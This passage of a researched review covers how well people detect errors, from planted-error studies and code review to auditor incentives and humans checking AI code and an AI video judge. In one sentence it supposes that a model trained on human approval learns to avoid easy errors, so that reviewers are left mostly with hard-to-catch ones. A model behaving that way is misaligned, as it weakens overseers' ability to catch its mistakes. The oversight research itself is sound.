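The formula assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, and a larger sample can't correct the estimate if they aren't. If the program had 100 real errors and testers found 35% of them, they would still report 35, and the formula would still give 15 as the number left when the true number was 65. If the program had 39 real errors and testers found 90% of them, the estimate would again be 15, but only four would be left.

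### Testing the assumption by running programs

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a direct test using 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions of these programs, each with one planted error, and measured difficulty by how long a program typically ran before it failed. Some planted errors were very hard to find, as were some of the programmers' own, so the two kinds were roughly comparable overall. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, which the simple model does not allow. Occasionally, a planted error corrected one of the programmer's own.

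Later researchers used software to plant the errors. In mutation testing, the software makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus replaced with a minus, a reversed condition or a deleted statement. The researchers then run tests and count how many of the mutants give a wrong result.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with 38 real faults in a program from the European Space Agency. Sets of 100 tests exposed 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults on average. In seven smaller programs where engineers had planted faults by hand, the tests exposed at least 90% of the mutants on average, but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults, depending on the program. A single test had a 14% chance of exposing a real fault in the space program and a 3.5% chance of exposing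 a hand-planted fault in the others.

The engineers tried to make their faults realistic, but the team that commissioned them discarded about 38% of the faults as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard, which probably explains much of the difference. Differences between the programs could also matter, because no program had both real and hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues checked whether the space program just had better tests and found that its mutants were harder to expose than those in most of the other programs. Its real faults therefore do seem to have been easier to detect than the hand-planted ones.

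In other programs, mutants were a less complete substitute for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they added a test that exposed it to the developers' existing tests. For 73% of the faults, the added test also exposed at least one more mutant, so a developer trying to catch every mutant would have had a reason to write it. For the other 95, it exposed no additional mutants. Better software for making mutants could have produced suitable ones for 32 of these faults, but the researchers knew of no small change that would work for the other 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, which is difficult to imitate by changing one symbol in a correct one.

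Researchers also disagree about whether tests that catch more mutants catch more real faults. Just and colleagues found that they usually do, even among tests that ran the same parts of the code. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger sets of tests expose more mutants and more real faults. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was weak, and fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. The sets that exposed the most mutants still exposed significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets did. Mutants can therefore help a developer choose better tests, but they don't show what share of the real faults those tests will expose.

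These experiments used automated tests, not people reading code. Tests can catch a fault that crashes a program on every run even if it is hard to see on the page, and they may miss an obvious mistake in code that rarely runs. Still, the results show that how people make and select planted errors can greatly change the detection rate.

### What the first reviewer leaves behind

Errors that vary in difficulty cause a further problem, even if the planted ones match the original mix perfectly. Suppose that a manuscript has 100 errors. Reviewers catch half of them 80% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The first reviewer finds 40 easy errors and five hard ones, a detection rate of 45%. The author corrects those, and the manuscript goes to other reviewers with exactly the same abilities:

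| Reviewer | Errors present | Share that are hard | Detection rate | Found so far | Found so far if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Second | 55 | 82% | 23% | 57.5% | 70% |
| Third | 42.5 | 95% | 13% | 63% | 83% |

The detection rate falls because earlier review removed the errors that were easier to see, leaving mostly ones that are hard to find.

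The same calculation works for any mix. If m is the average detection rate across all the errors and v is the variance of those rates, the second reviewer's rate is

m − v / (1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.45 and v is 0.35², or 0.1225, which gives 0.23. If all errors are equally hard to catch, v is zero and the second reviewer catches the same share of the remaining errors as the first caught of the original ones. If reviewers always catch some errors and never catch the rest, the second reviewer finds nothing new. With an average of 29%, as on the first paper of the *BMJ* training trial, a second reviewer could find anywhere from none to 29% of the remaining errors.

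The calculation assumes that an error that is hard for one reviewer to find is hard for all of them. Reviewers with different strengths do better, as Harding and Trotman found when they paired junior and senior auditors.

An author can also change the mix of errors before review. If the author learns from corrections to avoid easy errors, as a model trained on human approval might, the reviewer will see only hard ones and catch 10% of them. A planted-error test that still used the old mix would give a catch rate of 45%. Although the real catch rate is lower, the reviewer may miss fewer errors in total. If the author stops making the 50 easy errors, the reviewer misses 45 errors instead of 55, but if the author replaces them with hard errors, for 100 hard errors in all, the reviewer misses 90.

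### Three readers of the same hundred papers

Natural errors can show whether the errors one reader finds hard to spot are also hard for other readers. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015) had three scientists separately read 100 reports of clinical trials. Journals had retracted half of the reports, but the scientists did not know which. They looked for discrepancies, mostly pairs of statements or figures that could not both be true, such as subgroups of five, five and six patients in a trial of 15. They typically spent 23 minutes on a report.

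The researchers counted 479 discrepancies, after discussing each candidate and keeping only those that the whole team accepted. The three scientists had found 446 of them. If all discrepancies had been equally hard, a 37% chance for each scientist would best fit the total number of finds. The results differ clearly from what that would predict:

| Who found the discrepancy | Actual number | Expected if all were equally hard |
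|---|---|---|
| One scientist | 299 | 261 |
| Two scientists | 78 | 155 |
| All three | 69 | 31 |

All three scientists found 69 of the discrepancies, more than twice the expected number. The number that only one scientist found was also higher than expected. Differences in skill can't explain the 69, because they would make it rarer for all three to find the same discrepancy. Some discrepancies were evidently much easier to find than others.

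A fourth reader, a senior scientist, found the other 33 errors, which the first three had all missed. Nobody knows how many errors all four missed. Studies of natural errors always have this gap, which makes readers look better than they are because the errors that are hardest to find are the most likely to be missing from the count.

An academic quickly found three errors in the paper on discrepancies and wondered whether the researchers had inserted them to test their readers, according to Times Higher Education's *Mistakes found in paper that identified retraction-error link* (2015).

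### Thirty-nine discrepancies in one trial report

Members of the same group at Imperial College London also tested many more readers. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure. The report had passed peer review and, after critics complained, a second review by the editors and a new statistical review. The researchers had found 37 discrepancies in it. For example, it gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, though each patient counts for 0.5%.

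The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. These readers found two that the researchers had missed, which brought the total to 39. On average, each reader found only 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often.

The figures implied that one patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values, and none of the 260 readers noticed. If every discrepancy had been as easy to find as the average one, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. A journal can't assume that having many readers is enough to catch the errors its reviewers missed.

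The detection rates of 4.7% for natural errors and 29% for planted ones in the *BMJ* trial are hard to compare because the two groups of readers were very different. Half of the 260 readers in the natural-error study were medical students, and although the researchers had asked all of them to look for discrepancies, only 30% said they had done so in both of the main tables. Readers who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes found 11.5%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the *BMJ* result. But the tasks also differed. The *BMJ* reviewers were looking for major flaws of method, and a reviewer may reasonably care more about biased randomisation than about an impossible percentage. The natural-error study also covers only one report, which the researchers chose because it had so many discrepancies.

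### Security defects that reviewers of Chromium OS caught and missed

Records from software projects make it possible to compare the errors that reviewers caught with those that escaped the same kind of review. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They searched reviewers' comments for words that suggest a security problem and confirmed 516 reviews in which somebody had caught one. They then took security defects that the project had fixed later, traced each one back to the changes that caused it, and found 374 reviews that had approved such changes. These are some of the most common types:

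| Type of defect | Caught in review | Escaped review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Weak control over who can do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

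Two of these types involve resources such as blocks of memory. In one, a program never releases a block and so wastes it. In the other, it uses a block after releasing it and may read or overwrite something else. Reviewers caught nearly all the recorded cases where a program failed to release a resource, but hardly any where it used one after releasing it. Paul and colleagues explain that a reviewer can see a missing release in a few lines, but has to follow a resource through much more of the code to know whether it still exists. Checking whether a program handles bad input safely often requires running it.

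These shares are not detection rates, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. If they found most of the escaped defects but only a tenth of those that reviewers caught, the true detection rates would be far higher than the table suggests. The method may also exaggerate the differences between types. The search words included the names of several dangerous functions, so reviews that mentioned them were easy to find, while a dangerous function that escaped review may never have caused a problem that anyone reported. Still, the contrast between 71 to 4 and 3 to 62 is probably too large for this bias to explain fully.

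The mix of defect types affects the detection rate in planted-error studies of code. An experimenter who copied the mix that reviewers usually catch would plant many dangerous functions and missing releases, and would get a high detection rate. Braz and colleagues avoided this by planting failures to check input, but they put them in a short, self-contained change. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change was spread over more directories.

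Changes with more reviewers were not significantly more likely to have their defects caught, which fits the calculation about second reviewers. This is weak support, because teams may assign more people to the changes they find hardest to judge. That could also help explain why reviewers with more reviewing experience were less likely to catch a defect, although Paul and colleagues suspect that people who review a lot become tired or hurried.

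### How planted errors can be too easy or too hard

The simplest way to plant an error is to change one thing in one place, such as altering a number, reversing a condition or leaving out a step. Authors who misunderstand their subject can build a whole piece of work on the misunderstanding, as the programmers with the wrong algorithms did. Their work may be consistent throughout, but a planted error may contradict a sentence that the experimenter forgot to change. A reader can notice that contradiction without understanding the subject.

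A paper with nine major errors may also make reviewers more alert. Something similar seems to happen in ordinary reviews. In Chromium OS, the odds of catching a security defect were more than four times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers look harder at code that has already had a bug.

Other features make planted errors harder to find than real ones. Experimenters may discard errors that everybody would find, because these reveal little about who is a good checker. They also often start from competent work, so a planted error may have no others near it to alert the reader. Real errors tend to come in groups, so a reader who finds two has a reason to look for a third. In the study of 100 trial reports, 34 had no discrepancies, while the 50 retracted reports had 348 of the 479 discrepancies.

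### When a planted-error rate is an upper bound

A variance can't be negative, so the formula for the second reviewer never gives a higher detection rate than the first reviewer's. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore an upper bound on the rate for natural errors that have already survived a similar check. This assumes that the planted errors are at least as easy to find as those in unchecked work, and that the next checker has much the same strengths as the people in the experiment and takes no more care than they did.

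These conditions plausibly hold for many published papers and approved programs. Authors usually reread their work and colleagues may comment on it, so the first official reviewer sees only the errors that remain. Errors are also rarer in ordinary work than in an experiment, which should lower the detection rate further.

The bound can fail when experimenters have picked hard errors, like the faults that survived the 38% cull. It can also fail for first drafts, which may still have many obvious mistakes, and for checkers who have different knowledge or can run the code instead of only reading it. Some reviewers, like Greenhalgh, notice more than they list, and for them the rate is a bound only on what they would report.

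Experimenters can better approximate the errors that survive review by planting ones that somebody has already missed, as the Boston researchers did with some of their mammograms. A software team could give new reviewers the 374 changes that Chromium OS reviewers approved. Such a test would probably give a lower and more realistic detection rate than one with invented errors, but it would still include only defects that somebody eventually found.

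## Trials of checklists, incentives and adversarial roles

Choosing planted errors more carefully makes detection rates more realistic but doesn't raise them. Checkers miss errors because they aren't looking for them, don't know enough to recognise them, or would rather not report them. The *BMJ* trained its reviewers to fix the lack of knowledge but could not confirm a lasting gain. Other researchers have given checkers instructions and checklists, changed what they earn by reporting errors, or appointed somebody to argue against the work.

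### Being told to look for security flaws

In the holiday-program experiment, every programmer got a warning, and only after a first reading. In *Less is More*, Braz and three colleagues compared people who had a security instruction from the start with people who never had one. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that let users register with a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities:

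- When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password. Anyone who could open the log could read them.
- The program scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that runs so fast that an attacker can try enormous numbers of guesses.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group got no special instruction. The researchers told the second that they were interested in security issues, and explained what a vulnerability is. The other two got the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The other had seven, all relevant to this code.

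| Group | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction only | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and seven questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Counting both vulnerabilities, the instruction raised the probability of detection about 4.5 times, from 12% in the uninstructed group (8 finds and 58 misses) to 54% in the three instructed groups together (127 finds and 107 misses). The abstract reports an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is an odds ratio, which these counts put at about 8.6. Detection of the weak scrambling roughly tripled, while detection of the leak rose about fifteenfold, though only one uninstructed person had found it.

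Some participants may have stopped after finding one vulnerability, as Greenhalgh said reviewers do when they find a fatal flaw. The researchers allowed for this by counting everyone who found one vulnerability as having found both, and the instructed groups still did significantly better. The advantage also remained after the researchers controlled for review time, so the instruction did more than slow people down.

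Neither checklist improved on the bare instruction, although both pointed towards the two vulnerabilities. The groups were small, so a gain of up to about 20 percentage points is possible, but the results don't suggest one. Of the 76 people given a checklist, 32 thought it was helpful.

The participants' explanations suggest why. Those without the instruction who missed the leak mostly said they had been concentrating on something else or had overlooked it. Those who missed the weak scrambling most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, even in the groups that had the instruction or a checklist. One person with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and thought it was a good choice. Even when a checklist reminds reviewers to check for a safe method, they still have to know which methods are safe.

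The experiment gives less information about the drawbacks of telling reviewers to look for security flaws. The researchers reported no count of false alarms, so the instructed reviewers may have found more partly because they flagged anything that looked suspicious. The researchers had also removed other problems from the code, so the experiment could not show whether people looking for security flaws missed ordinary bugs more often. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 gave up before the end. If impatient people left some groups more often than others, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

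Older experiments with checklists had mixed results. According to *Less is More*, undergraduates in one study found more problems and raised half as many false alarms when they used a checklist, but several other studies found no difference in the number of defects detected.

### A fraud questionnaire

Auditors have long used lists of "red flags", warning signs such as a dominant chief executive or managers whose bonuses depend on profit. Pincus (1989) tested such a questionnaire on auditors from a large accounting firm. The auditors assessed the risk of fraud in two cases, one with a fraud and one without. Some used the questionnaire and others relied on their own judgment.

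Auditors with the questionnaire considered more warning signs, and different auditors considered much the same ones. But their assessments were no better than those of auditors without it in the case without fraud, and were worse in the fraud case. A firm that inspected only their paperwork would have wrongly concluded that the questionnaire helped.

A long checklist may dilute the signs of fraud. Suppose a questionnaire has 50 questions and a fraudulent company gives a worrying answer to five of them. An auditor who noticed those five things unprompted might be alarmed, but one who has also written down 45 reassuring answers may feel that the company did well. In a real audit, managers who know the standard questions can also prepare for them.

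Pincus's result isn't a reason for auditors to avoid standard procedures, because the partners who found all four frauds in the experiment by Jamal and colleagues also followed one. Their procedure made them combine the questionable items, whereas Pincus's questionnaire only helped auditors collect warning signs.

### A guideline or a statistician

At *Medicina Clínica*, a medical journal in Barcelona, Cobo and colleagues (2007) tested the effects of suggesting reporting guidelines to reviewers and of adding a statistical reviewer. They randomly assigned 129 real papers to four kinds of review: the usual kind, the usual kind with a suggested guideline, the usual kind with a statistical reviewer, and the usual kind with both. Two assessors graded each paper before and after review, without knowing which kind it had received.

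The researchers followed 115 papers to the end. Adding a statistician raised the quality score by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). For comparison, the papers that the journal eventually rejected had started about 15 points below those it accepted. Suggesting a guideline raised the score by only 0.9 points (interval −0.3 to 2.1), so it may have had no effect.

Because reviewers can easily ignore a suggestion, Cobo and colleagues (2011) ran a second trial with an additional review that looked specifically for guideline items missing from the papers. They assigned 51 papers to get this review and 41 to get only the usual ones. Quality on a five-point scale improved by 0.25 points more with the additional review, but the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.54. Quality improved in 43% of the papers with the additional review and 20% of the others.

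The guidelines probably helped in the second trial, but the control papers had no additional reviewer, so part of the benefit may have come from having another person read the paper. Authors also followed the additional reviewers' suggestions less than they followed the usual reviewers'. During review, authors can add a description of how patients were randomised, but they can't randomise patients after the study is finished.

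Both trials measured how much a paper improved, and an author may improve a paper without fixing its worst error. With that caveat, the results agree with those for the program code. A checklist did little for reviewers whose job was already to find problems, whereas a statistician brought knowledge that the other reviewers lacked. However, journals do not have enough statisticians to review every paper.

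### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluter

Instructions and checklists help only if checkers want to find errors. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had good reasons not to. Since 1996, the state has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

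*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly auditing worked when factories chose and paid their own auditors. A factory could choose an auditor who was known to be lenient, and a strict auditor could expect to lose business. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and analysis at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

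The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They had to give up a client after three years, could audit only a limited number of factories, and could lose their certification for false reports. The regulator still believed the reports were unreliable and hardly used them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement at 233 factories, chosen at random from 473. The other 240 kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

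1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

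Even a 20% rate of back-checks is a threat to an auditor who invents readings at many factories. If each factory independently has a one in five chance of a visit, an auditor who invents the readings at ten factories has only about an 11% chance that none of them will be visited.

### What the new system changed

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor who makes up a figure presumably wants one that passes without looking suspiciously good.

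Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 29 percentage points more readings as legal than the back-checks found. The new system reduced this excess by 23 points, or about 80%, to roughly five. The remaining excess is a net figure, so auditors may also have wrongly reported some legal readings as over the limit. But on average, auditors under the new system still reported slightly less pollution than the back-checks found, which suggests that they hadn't overcorrected.

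Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that it reported more pollution at factories in the new system. The firms could measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the factory wasn't choosing or paying them, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

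Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, and water pollution accounted for most of the difference. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

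The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. There were too few factories to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some of them would hardly work alone. An auditor who got higher pay but no back-checks could keep the money and go on inventing figures. Even with back-checks, auditors would still gain from being lenient if factories could choose them. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, the fee wouldn't cover the measurements.

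When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at factories in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the other factories. This hints that the bonus had an effect, but the comparison was not randomised and relies on the researchers having estimated the trend correctly. They also found tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

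The new fee was almost double the old average, and the back-checks cost extra. Much of the increase paid for work that auditors had previously skipped.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the colleges could measure pollution at least as well as the auditors. That isn't true of every kind of checking. If a second rater is no better than the first at following a long argument, a bonus for agreement would encourage raters to guess what the other will write.

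### Paying referees and error hunters

Most journals don't pay their referees. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to see whether payment and other incentives would speed up reviews. They gave one group six weeks to write a report and another group four. They offered a third group $100 for meeting a four-week deadline, and told a fourth group that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

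The shorter deadline cut the median time from 48 days to 36, and the $100 payment cut it by about another eight days. Publishing the times had a smaller effect. Report quality hardly changed, but the researchers judged it by the reports' length and whether editors followed the advice. Neither measure would reveal whether referees had missed more errors. The payment also went to anyone who was punctual, so the experiment couldn't show whether paying referees can make them check more carefully.

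The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme, which runs from February 2024 to January 2028, pays reviewers to find errors in published papers. It copies the "bug bounties" that software companies offer to outsiders who find flaws in their products. Reviewers examine a paper along with its data and code, and they receive a basic fee and a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors they find. The programme makes the final decision about severity, so reviewers can't earn more just by exaggerating. Authors must agree to the review, and the programme also pays them if their work proves reliable.

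Malte Elson, the psychologist who co-founded the programme, argues that science doesn't correct its errors well enough. His example in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* is an influential 2010 paper on government debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Nobody noticed a mistake in their spreadsheet for three years, until a doctoral student tried to reproduce their results for a class.

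In mid-2024, The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported that the programme had completed one review and had 12 under way. In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced that a reviewer had found a major error in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues, which linked police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. The error affected one of the paper's main conclusions, and the programme recommended a correction. The paper had passed peer review and been in print for over six years. Its authors discussed the finding openly, and other researchers praised them for it.

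These reviews show that a paid specialist with access to the data can find serious errors that a journal's reviewers missed. They can't show that the bonus was the reason, because no comparison group is checking the same papers for a flat fee. The programme also aims to estimate how common errors are, but authors who suspect a problem in their paper have more reason to refuse. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that authors had already refused for two selected papers, and that the programme planned to cover more than 100 papers in four years. Its budget is 250,000 Swiss francs, or less than 2,500 francs per paper for fees, bonuses and administration combined.

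Bounties become a weaker incentive as errors become rarer. Suppose a thorough check takes ten hours and has a 60% chance of finding a serious error if there is one, and the bonus is 1,000 francs. If half of all papers have such an error, the reviewer's average bonus is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 300 francs, or 30 francs an hour. If only one paper in 50 has one, the average falls to 12 francs, or 1.20 francs an hour. A basic fee gives the reviewer a reason to start, but very little reason to keep looking after the first hour. Gujarat's auditors did not have this problem, because back-checks tested their work whether the factory was clean or dirty. An employer who plants errors in the work can reward thoroughness in the same way, however few natural errors remain.

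### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Checkers may also miss an error because everyone in the group views the work the same way and nobody wants to disagree. After the Enron scandal, American auditing standards began to require every audit team to discuss how the client might commit and conceal fraud.

Carpenter (2007) tested these "brainstorming" sessions with teams of practising auditors. Members first listed possible frauds and judged the risk separately, then did both again as a group. The teams came up with fewer ideas in total but more good ones, including some that no member had thought of alone. They also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had beforehand, particularly when the case contained a fraud.

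Risk ratings rose more in the cases with fraud than in those without, which suggests that the discussion made teams better at telling the two apart. If it had only made auditors more suspicious, ratings should have risen about equally in both. But Carpenter measured ideas and risk ratings, and a team that correctly suspects a fraud still has to find it. Some of Jamal's partners correctly suspected fraud and still found none of the frauds. A higher rating for an honest client also costs money if it leads to unnecessary tests.

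Organisations can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view regardless of their own opinion. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three versions of this role with sincere disagreement, in groups discussing a legal case about compensation for an injury. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than those who faced any version of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

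People may take an objection less seriously if they know the speaker has to make it. Appointed critics may give up sooner, because winning doesn't matter to them. But Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas about a question with no right answer, so their results don't show that sincere dissenters would find more errors in a proof or a set of accounts.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) measured how groups seek information, which is closer to checking. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, gave each group a business decision to make, and recorded what further information it requested. Groups usually asked for information that supported the option they already preferred. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

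An organisation cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but it can choose checkers who already hold different views and ask for each one's judgment before they hear the others'. It also has to tolerate their dissent afterwards, which Andersen failed to do with Carl Bass. Nobody blames a devil's advocate for objecting, so the role may be useful where honest critics have reason to keep quiet.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

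Telling people to look for a particular kind of flaw counters inattention. It helped most with the password leak, which most programmers could understand once they thought about security. Short bursts of frequent targets similarly help people who search images. Both remedies may also increase false alarms. Brainstorming and dissent help when a group has settled on one interpretation too early, which is also a kind of inattention, but they can't produce an objection that nobody in the group knows enough to make.

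Independent pay and back-checks help when auditors are unwilling to report flaws. They changed the behaviour of auditors who had been dishonest despite their degrees, certificates and standard forms. The same incentives would probably lead people who can't recognise a flaw to write longer reviews and make more guesses.

None of these remedies adds much to what checkers know. In the trials described here, the clearest gain from added knowledge came when the journal in Barcelona brought in a statistician. When no available specialist knows enough to check the work, AI assistance is one of the few alternatives.

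An employer can find out why its checkers fail to report errors by changing one thing at a time for the same kind of work. A general warning can show whether they had not been looking, as it did with the holiday program. If they report more when their pay no longer depends on a favourable verdict, they had been withholding errors they noticed. If neither change helps, a better checklist or a larger bonus is unlikely to help either.

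## Experiments with people checking AI output

People who check AI work can miss errors for the same reasons as any other checkers. They also lose some of the usual clues, because an AI system can return complete, tidy work whether or not it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers cope with this when an AI agent writes their code.

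### Defects that passed the visible checks

The 36 participants each used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed a set of ready-made checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect, a planted error that the checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in their work.

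They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds as well. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

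Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the ready-made checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks of their own | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

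So in 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In many of the general checks, the participant reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. Asking the agent means relying on the party being checked, a little like an auditor who asks Wirecard for its bank statement, but the agent may well find its mistake if the request says what to look for.

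### Confidence, skill and a recent failure

Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence four or five out of five, and the average rating was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. These ratings would have been almost no help in deciding which code to check again.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who gave higher ratings in general were not reliably more thorough, so the ratings help only in comparing one person's tasks with each other. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they caught as on those they missed (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of the difference is presumably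 time spent on repairs.

Detection rose with skill. The six people who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced ones fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Fix rates varied even more between defects, from 8% for one that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable to 75% for the one involving refunds. The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

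The fix rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks after this feedback, but they recognised more of the defects. The feedback may have worked like the warning in the holiday-program experiment, though participants had also had more practice by then.

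A visible failure may have a similar but briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that failure puts people on guard and a single success relaxes them again, but they call the evidence suggestive. The 50% figure comes from 12 people and the 9% figure from six.

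The 9% is also too low for this explanation. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed 39%, so if alarm had simply worn off, the six people should have fixed about the same share. Chance or harder tasks could have lowered their rate, although the difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for each task's difficulty. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the overall rate after a visible failure is 40%, or 14 of 35, but the two groups' successes add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate rises from 9% to 18%.

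Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and several participants said they became suspicious. Given the prevalence effect, people would probably catch fewer silent defects from an agent that was nearly always right. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that he or she would have checked serious work more carefully.

### Experts checking an AI judge

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from one to five on features such as factual accuracy and pacing. To test whether people notice its mistakes, Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) recruited 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience. These experts first scored 12 videos on ten features without help. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

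The researchers replaced some of the system's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 26 planted errors left.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right. That is a d′ of about 1.1, so they could tell good scores from bad ones, but not well. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong. At that rate, if an expert doesn't object to a score, the chance that it is wrong falls only from 25% to 17%.

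The experts caught larger errors more often. They objected to 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, the largest error a five-point scale allows. All of these errors should have been fairly easy to check, because the researchers kept only those that a person could verify from the video without outside knowledge.

One natural error did require outside knowledge. A biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. EduPanel flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in their unaided scores. One expert remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

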